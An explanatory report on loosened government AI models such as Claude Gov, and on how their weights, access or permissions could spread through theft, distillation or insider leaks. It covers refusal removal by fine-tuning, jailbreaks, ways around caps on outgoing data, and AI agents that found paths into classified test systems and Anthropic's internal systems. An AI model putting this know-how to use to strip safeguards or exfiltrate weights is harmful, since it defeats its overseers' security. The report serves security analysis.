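# Spread of Permissive Government AI Models Beyond Their Intended Users

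## What a permissive government model is and what can spread from it

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, mostly to avoid giving dangerous or illegal help. But governments also use these models, and a refusal that makes sense for the public can get in the way of an official's work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An analyst reading secret cables or an officer planning an operation could expect refusals more often.

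Some developers supply government customers, especially the US military and intelligence agencies, with *permissive government variants*, versions of their models that refuse fewer requests. These variants could spread beyond their intended users in several ways. A foreign intelligence service might steal one, or an employee might leak it. An ally or a contractor might receive it legitimately and pass it on. A police department or a company might ask for the same terms. How much this matters depends partly on which restrictions the developer loosened and partly on whether anyone can undo the spread.

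### Where refusals come from and how a developer loosens them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and running the model means using them to compute an answer to a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called *open-weight models*.

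*Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of training on chosen examples that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it, among other methods, to teach a model which requests to decline. A *refusal* is when a model declines to answer for reasons of safety or policy. For example, when The Intercept, an investigative news outlet, asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it replied that it could not. Refusals learned in training are stored in the weights, so a copy of the weights includes them. More fine-tuning can weaken them, and some people who download open-weight models do this deliberately (*refusal removal*).

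*Outer filters* are separate software, often a smaller model called a classifier, that screens requests to the main model and its answers. The host can tighten them or switch them off within hours without changing the weights, and a thief who copies only the weights does not get the filters.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, without changing its weights or filters. The mere possibility of one can be enough to make a government act. Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that in June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary with concerns that someone could jailbreak Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Both models went offline within days.

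*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only enough access to the original model to collect its answers, not a copy of its weights. The new model can pick up the original's behavior as well as its skills. If the original answers questions that other models refuse, training on those answers can teach the new model to do the same.

A developer can therefore loosen a model in its weights, in its filters or only in its usage policy. The court order describes all three layers for Claude. It comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, Claude's developer, brought against the Department of Defense (the Department of War, in the current administration's usage) over the department's treatment of the company in a dispute about military use. The commercial Claude has training that shapes its behavior, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene,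 and a usage policy that customers agree to. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only some of this protection. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic loosened its written policy first. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains that, in the Claude 3 era, the company wrote exceptions to its usage policy that let a few selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as warning of military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed. By January 2026, according to the court, the policy for the Department's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal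 autonomous warfare throughout, but it had no technical means of enforcing either.

The three kinds of loosening differ in what they give someone who steals the model. If the developer relaxed only the contract, a stolen copy refuses as much as the public model does. If the developer switched off the filters, the thief gains little from that, because stolen weights come without filters anyway. The thief gets a model trained to be more compliant only if the developer changed the weights.

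### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the clearest documented case of a change in the weights. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, describes a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. The Department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025. When Anthropic announced the models publicly in June 2025, it wrote that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", that they handled intelligence documents, important languages and cybersecurity data better, and that they had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as every other Claude model.

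Those claims are compatible, but the second is weaker than it sounds. It tells the reader which tests Anthropic ran. The announcement gave no scores. A test for help with biological weapons would also hardly register a new willingness to summarize a secret cable, which is the one loosening that the announcement mentions. (A public model has some reason to balk at a document with classification markings, since a member of the public who holds one has probably come by it improperly.)

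In the complaint, Anthropic describes permissiveness that extends well beyond classified documents. It says Claude Gov refuses fewer of the requests that the company forbids its civilian customers to make, and its examples include military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because it was arguing in court that it had been an accommodating supplier, but the statement is still the developer's description of its own product.

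Claude Gov is only one of the products Anthropic sells to officials. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists "Claude Gov models" and "Claude for Government" as separate offerings. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that the latter includes Fable 5.1, part of a line that Anthropic released widely to the public. According to the court order, Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government. Taken literally, that would make the tuned models available to congressional staff and court clerks. It seems more likely that the court confused the two product names, since Anthropic had limited Claude Gov to users in classified environments and its own complaint mentions only "Anthropic services" for the three branches.

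Mythos is a related case. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes Fable as a limited version of Mythos and reports that Anthropic tightly restricts access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) states that verified public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud since November 2026. Unlike Claude Gov, which is tuned for its government users, Mythos is the restricted tier of a product line.

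### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

The evidence for an OpenAI counterpart is more complicated. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, and in September 2026 it published what it had learned about OpenAI in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. One contract version, numbered P00003, expanded a July 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The text does not list the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

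The document appeared to be final. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. OpenAI and the government had also signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit then confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed and executed one.

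Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication's reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested in an interview that the document might be a draft, but could not explain what it was or why the Department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

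OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had never agreed to the phrase, and that the Department had proposed it in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The next version of the contract, signed on February 27 to cover classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, so it doesn't settle the matter.

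Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards on the model being used". Months earlier, however, OpenAI had written in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it would run its own filters on the deployment.

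OpenAI itself says the Department proposed the wording, so the Pentagon did want a model that seldom refuses. The heading in the February 27 version suggests that the Mission Models remained after the disputed definition of them was removed. It is still unclear whether OpenAI built them to refuse rarely, because the denial covered the contract's wording and not the models' behavior, and neither spokesperson gave a refusal rate. Khlaaf reads more into the phrase than it requires, since a model could answer nearly everything a targeting officer asks and still decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. OpenAI's assurance does not rule out a permissive model, because one with safety training and guardrails can still refuse far less than the public version. The signed contract would narrow the question, but neither side had produced it when The Intercept published.

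OpenAI also wrote that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these laboratories and made the claim the day after signing its own deal. The court's findings on Claude Gov support part of the claim, since the monitor cannot intervene and the limits on use are purely contractual, but they do not show that Anthropic dropped the safety training.

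### Where the models run, and who can reach the weights

Agencies run government models on commercial clouds with government security accreditation for sensitive but unclassified work, and on classified networks for secret work. Claude received the highest levels of accreditation for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said that Claude Gov can operate in top secret environments.

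Most users have no access to the model's weights. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early 2026 the military had deeply integrated Claude into the Maven Smart System, a tool built with the technology company Palantir that gives troops a single picture of incoming intelligence and runs on Amazon's cloud. A soldier using Maven sends requests and reads answers. Copying the model would require access to the servers that hold the weights or to the developer's own storage. Presumably only system administrators, some engineers at the cloud provider or contractor, and the developer's staff have that access, though their number is not public.

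The developers differ in how much custody of their models they keep. Anthropic's role ends when it hands the finished model to the Department or to a primary defense contractor, and someone else then guards the weights. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the Department's prompts. OpenAI says it deploys only through the cloud, keeps running and updating its filters, and has security-cleared staff involved. It also says it puts no models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field. This matters for security as well as policy, because an enemy could capture a drone or laptop that holds the weights.

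The number of deployments is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to run AI on its classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. Not all of these companies necessarily supply a permissive variant, and some may provide only chips or hosting. Reflection makes open-source AI. If the public can already download a model, someone who steals the government version gains only its additional tuning.

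### Four things that can spread

**A copy of the weights** cannot be recalled. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed, so it could not switch off a stolen copy either. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic improves on it only by training a replacement, so a stolen copy stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft while public models improve.

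**Access to a hosted model.** An outsider might use a borrowed login, a stolen key or a contractor's connection to send requests to a model that stays on its host's servers. The host can cut off this access, even for every customer at once. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). But the host has to notice the intruder first, and on a classified network the developer may be unable to see who is sending requests. Cutting off access also doesn't retrieve answers the intruder has already saved.

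**The tuned behavior.** A model's readiness to answer can spread even if nobody copies the model itself. An outsider with access might distill it into another system by training that system on the model's outputs. The developer might also reuse the government training examples, deliberately or by accident, in a commercial product. The developer can fix its own product by retraining or replacing the model, but it cannot do this when someone else holds the weights. Closing the outsider's account does not change a model already trained on the outputs.

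The **permission** is the right to use a model for things that the developer's public policy forbids, and it can spread even if none of the model's files leave their intended location. It already varies with the contract through which a customer buys. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that when OpenAI's own terms barred military use, the Pentagon had access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was not subject to the same policies. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that an "any lawful use" clause be added to every contract through which the Department buys AI services. OpenAI's February agreement allows "all lawful purposes", with some stated limits, and the Pentagon used the phrase "lawful operational use" when it announced the May deals. Such an *all-lawful-uses term* replaces the developer's list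 of forbidden uses with the limits set by law.

A permission is legally easy to withdraw, since the parties can amend the contract or let it lapse, and OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. But a customer that has built its work around a permission will resist losing it, and other customers will have seen that the developer was willing to grant it. Anthropic's exceptions have so far only broadened, from intelligence analysis to offensive cyber operations in under two years.

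### Whether a government variant has leaked

Neither the court record nor the reporting on these contracts describes a leak of Claude Gov, an OpenAI Mission Model or any other permissive government variant. The court record is slightly stronger evidence than the reporting, because the Pentagon was trying to show that Anthropic endangered national security and a known leak would have helped its case. According to the court's summary, the memorandum the Pentagon relied on raised hidden backdoors, sabotage and hostile statements to the press, but did not allege that Anthropic had let a model leak.

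That is modest evidence, since the Pentagon is unlikely to disclose a breach of a classified network in a public filing. Outsiders can see very little else. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents from four developers, many heavily redacted. The government withheld the descriptions of newly added deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. OpenAI had published only excerpts of its agreement, so The Intercept could not verify the company's account of it.

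An outsider therefore cannot learn from these papers how many copies of the weights exist, who may handle them, or whether anyone has to tell the developer if a copy goes missing. Anthropic may not be able to find out either once it has handed a model over. It sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores, and when Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a particular airstrike in Iran, he did not know.

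## Theft of model weights by outsiders

A permissive government variant normally exists in at least two places, the developer's storage and the network of the agency or contractor that runs it, and an outsider can attack either. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts and lists 38 ways to get at the files, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

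Using a stolen model costs little compared with training one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief also needs suitable chips and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), but RAND thought the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

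### How developers protect the weights

Encryption scrambles the weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. It works well for weights in storage or in transit. But the chips have to unscramble the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them.

*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine, including its administrators, cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. It still had weaknesses two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and that makers of commercial chips do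 not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. An attacker might also smuggle data out by combining operations that are each authorized. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware modules to seal the weights, partly because today's sealed hardware is too weak for the most sensitive national security sites.

Developers also limit who can access the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Someone who steals one employee's login therefore can't reach the weights alone. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

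The strictest measure is an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to outside networks. This prevents ordinary remote break-ins, but an attacker can still bring in malicious software on a portable device or inside purchased equipment. The Stuxnet worm reached the control systems of Iran's nuclear centrifuges even though they were not connected to the internet.

### Why the size of a model helps to protect it

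The weights of a leading model make a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or about a terabyte. The time needed to copy it over a network is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabit a second, which is 125 million bytes a second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
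- At 1 megabyte a second, it takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

At the slower speed, the thief would have to use the whole connection for 11.6 days, which the site's legitimate users would notice. A thief who tried to avoid notice by using only a tenth of the capacity would need about 116 days, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

Text takes up far less space than model weights. A 500-word answer is roughly 3 kilobytes, so a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second can still carry more than 300 such answers a second. A host can therefore cap outgoing data tightly enough to greatly slow the theft of weights without inconveniencing a moderate number of users. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary caps of this kind around the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower them over time until copying the weights before anyone noticed became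 very difficult. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware, so that it holds even when an attacker has taken over the software undetected.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outbound data. Some considered them incredibly useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right about different sites. Thiergart and colleagues state the assumption behind caps, that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the site. A public service that sends 10,000 answers a second needs about 30 megabytes a second, and at that speed a terabyte can be copied out in a little over nine hours. A classified network with a few thousand users could work with a far lower limit.

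Caps on transfer speed also help less with smaller files. A thief could copy out a model with 30 billion parameters in about eight hours even at 1 megabyte a second. If the government variant is a tuned open-weight model, the thief needs to steal only the changes, which developers can sometimes store in a much smaller file.

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. It also does not stop distillation, which uses the model's answers rather than its weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, from one model to another. That could make it cheaper to distill a rival model, and a competitor that can get most of what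 it wants this way has less reason to attempt a break-in.

### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

RAND grouped attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. A system at a given level would probably stop attackers in the matching class and any lower class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
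| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, multifactor login, standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
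| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for theft by a foreign government. The operations in the SL4 row are routine for the strongest states, each of which can carry out more than 100 a year. SL5 covers the few operations that a state treats as most important. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

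In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". The task force behind the SL5 standard, whose advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its March 2026 draft focuses on buildings and chips, which take years to prepare.

Published estimates put most developers well short of that. Lisa Thiergart, the standard's lead author, estimated in a talk called *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few beginning on SL4. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies slightly higher, at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is an audit, and the companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check. But if the estimates are about right, a capable foreign intelligence service could plausibly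 steal a developer's weights through a routine operation.

Some of RAND's experts would dispute this. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They agreed much more about amateurs and ordinary criminals, whose methods are better documented.

### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out

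In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at "sophisticated non-state actors". The standard commits Anthropic to protecting against activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack broadly without singling out a target. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

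The standard also covers only "basic" insiders, who lack access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it, whatever their skill. These are the employees best placed to copy the weights, although the two-person rule does constrain them. RAND's SL3 is more demanding here, since it is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic went further than SL3 requires on outgoing data, since RAND lists hardware limits on output only at SL4.

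Anthropic said it excluded strong states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon that a state could develop anyway, but less so for a model that US intelligence agencies value because it improves their work. A rival agency could presumably use it for the same work.

Later versions of the policy did not close the gap. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It describes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" as a likely requirement once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes the company's argument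 that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a developer that slows down by itself could fall behind. Anthropic does promise ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but that research will not protect model weights until it produces a working defense.

### The developer's servers and the classified host

A classified network already has much of what the SL5 paper recommends that developers build. The paper takes its building rules from the government's standard for secure rooms where officials handle highly secret material. It describes its vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to security clearances, but expresses doubt that private vetting will be enough. RAND also included protection equivalent to that for top secret information in SL5.

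A developer's research servers are harder to close off than a government network that only runs a finished model. Researchers need to experiment on the models, and they keep bringing in new data and software from outside. The government network can operate without much of this activity.

But the government's copy exists alongside the developer's, so it adds to the total risk of theft however well it is secured. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of getting the developer's copy and only a 1 percent chance of getting one from a classified site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is about 6 percent a year. With ten such sites, it is about 14 percent. RAND likewise warns that a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure extra copy even if the rest of the security is comprehensive.

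Someone also needs to check each host's security. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including logging, penetration tests and protection against insiders. It also sets conditions, such as vetting and monitoring, for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic sees nothing on the Pentagon's networks after the handover, so it has to rely on the host to monitor use there. Secrecy doesn't guarantee good security either. RAND's examples of organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

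### The test of Mythos on classified systems

A test in 2026 raised further doubts about the security of those networks. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The Economist printed Warner's remark a few days later, and about a week after that, social media users were spreading the claim that Mythos had "hacked the NSA".

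The journalist who wrote the Economist story called the viral version false, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*. Mythos had been used with other tools in an authorized exercise under specific simulated conditions. A US official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it had exploited them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, added that nobody had claimed the exercise compromised a real system, and that the AP account relied on one unnamed official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

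Some details still conflict. Constantin describes agencies running Mythos against their own classified environments, which is hard to reconcile with a simulation. Tom's Hardware dates the test to June 11, but that was the day Warner made his remark, and the test must have happened earlier if Rudd had already told him about it.

Even the cautious version matters for the security of weights, because the classified systems had flaws that a model could find in hours, and other models can probably find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good". But the test is weak evidence that an outsider could steal a model, because intelligence agencies set it up and gave Mythos access to the systems, whereas a foreign hacker would first have to get onto an isolated network. Nothing in the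 accounts indicates that the systems tested held any model's weights. The agencies can also fix the flaws Mythos found, which was the purpose of the test.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026, outsiders got into the internal systems of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways in through flaws in business software made by other companies. The Washington Post broke the story from a draft of Cathedral's report. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on the company's Slack chat system. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's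 *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had not reached the weights, the source code or users' conversations with Claude, and the press accounts of Cathedral's draft mention no claim that they had. Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which makes the 12-hour figure less impressive. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

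Both sides had reasons to present the story in their own favor. Cathedral sells cyber defenses, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of its program that pays researchers to find flaws. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He judged that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

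The separation between Anthropic's office systems and its weights apparently held, but the episode tested it only lightly. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and Anthropic shut it out within a day. A spy who got in unnoticed could spend months using account records and internal messages to work toward the weights. The messages may also be valuable in themselves. In a later study of the know-how behind AI progress, RAND observed that techniques are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

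### Whether anyone has stolen weights, and whether a state would want the permissive copy

As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that outsiders stole the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In its 2024 report, RAND counted one irreversible leak of such a model, and arguably two, but people with legitimate access leaked those copies. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. Most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the strongest states.

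A state has reasons to steal a leading American model, but it is less clear that it would make a special effort to steal the permissive version. *AI Security Priorities* warns that anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic concedes that this is probably easy, and that its own safeguards might therefore be unable to pass its tests if the weights got out. An intelligence service with competent engineers would save perhaps only a few weeks of work by taking a model that already refuses less.

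A foreign intelligence service might still want to steal Claude Gov to learn what American analysts ask of it and which inputs mislead it. A model adapted for operations would be a more attractive target. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA customizing Mythos, possibly for infiltrating Chinese and Iranian networks. Those two governments would obviously want a copy.

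But an intelligence service that had got into a classified network would have other things to steal. Moving a terabyte of weights risks exposing the intrusion, and the intelligence reports on the same network are smaller and probably more valuable. If the service mainly wants a capable model, the developer's ordinary commercial version is likely to be easier to steal and to have newer weights.

Criminals and activists would gain more than states from the permissive tuning, because fewer of them can retrain a large model. They are also more likely to sell or publish what they steal, whereas a state would probably keep its copy secret. However, SL3 and ASL-3 are designed to stop these attackers, who would also need expensive hardware to run a trillion-parameter model.

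## Leaks by cleared insiders and how often they happen

Someone whose job gives them access to a model can steal it without breaking in. A *cleared insider* is a person with a security clearance (the government's decision, after a background investigation, that someone may see classified information) who leaks or sells what they can reach. Classified networks, including those that host permissive government variants, depend on people with clearances. Researchers have kept lists of Americans who betrayed secrets since the 1940s, which allow a rough estimate of how likely an insider is to leak a model.

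### How often people with clearances spy

The Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after learning that the Navy radioman John Walker had been betraying secrets for about 20 years. The center's fourth study of known spies, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), counted 209 Americans who had committed espionage or closely related offenses. The 67 who began in 1990 or later are the better guide to the present, and they average about 2.6 new cases a year.

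In October 2019, 4,243,937 people held clearances that made them eligible for classified information, and 2,949,756 of them actually had access to it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). At 2.6 cases a year, the rate is about 0.6 cases a year per million clearance holders, or 0.9 per million people with access.

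Counting only the 37 recent spies known to have held a clearance lowers the rate to about 0.3 per million. Of the 67 recent spies, 29 had no clearance when they began spying. Since 1947, spies without a clearance have most often relied on an accomplice who had access, and many others have passed on unclassified information.

The figures for clearance holders are also unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reported 4,917,751 holders that year and noted that this was only the third official tally, so there are no good figures for most of the years Herbig studied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts about 5.4 million for October 2022, using a broader definition that adds people in sensitive jobs. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also found that 63 percent of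 the clearance statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete. Still, the available totals differ by less than a factor of two, and the number of spies could be wrong by far more than that.

Herbig could count only cases that had become public, which can take decades. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, later a lawyer at several US agencies, in 1983, and the government did not unseal the charges against her until 2013. The figures for recent years are therefore especially likely to be too low. The list includes some people who leaked to the press, and some who were never convicted because they had defected, died or received immunity. It omits leakers whom investigators never identified, those whose agencies dealt with the matter quietly, and foreign citizens.

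Other counts vary widely with the definition used. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, found 83 people who were arrested between November 1985 and the end of 2017 and convicted of taking Defense Department material. That is also about 2.6 a year, but the agreement means little because many of the same people are probably on both lists. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) found 1,485 spies between 1990 and 2019, or about 50 a year, by including commercial espionage. Divided among the 4.24 million clearance holders, that would be 12 cases per million person-years. This is too high a rate for cleared insiders, since people who steal trade secrets often have no clearance.

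Security violations are much more common than known espionage. GAO (2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recorded more than 800 violations at cleared contractors in fiscal 2025. A violation is not evidence of a leak, though some leaks presumably begin as violations.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

The chance of at least one leak depends on the yearly rate per person (*r*), the number of people with access (*n*) and the number of years (*t*):

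P = 1 − exp(−r·n·t)

The expected number of leaks is r·n·t. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of no leaks is exp(−r·n·t), so the probability of at least one is P = 1 − exp(−r·n·t). When r·n·t is small, P is almost equal to it.

The number of people who can copy the weights of a government variant is not public. If it were 500 and the model stayed in use for five years, the total would be 2,500 person-years of access. At 0.6 cases per million person-years, the expected number of leaks would be 0.0015, and the probability of a leak would be about 0.15 percent.

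Suppose there are five cases a year among 4 million clearance holders, or 1.25 per million. This allows for about as many undetected spies as known ones. The probability of at least one leak is then about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were 100 times higher, the expected number of leaks would be 0.31 and the probability about 27 percent.

The estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred, because the average clearance holder is not representative of engineers who look after a model's weights. People with that kind of access may leak far more often.

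### Insiders who took hacking tools

Most people on Herbig's list passed on information, but a model is software that the recipient can use, so the closest precedents are thefts of the government's hacking tools. Many of these tools rely on an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software.

Joshua Schulte wrote tools of this kind at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and for a time helped administer one of its servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the CIA moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he restored his own administrator rights over a project he had lost. His managers noticed, revoked the rights and warned him, but he had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. On the evening of April 20, after other developers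 had gone home, he used it to break into the backups, copy the unit's entire archive of tools and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks, which began publishing from it in March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

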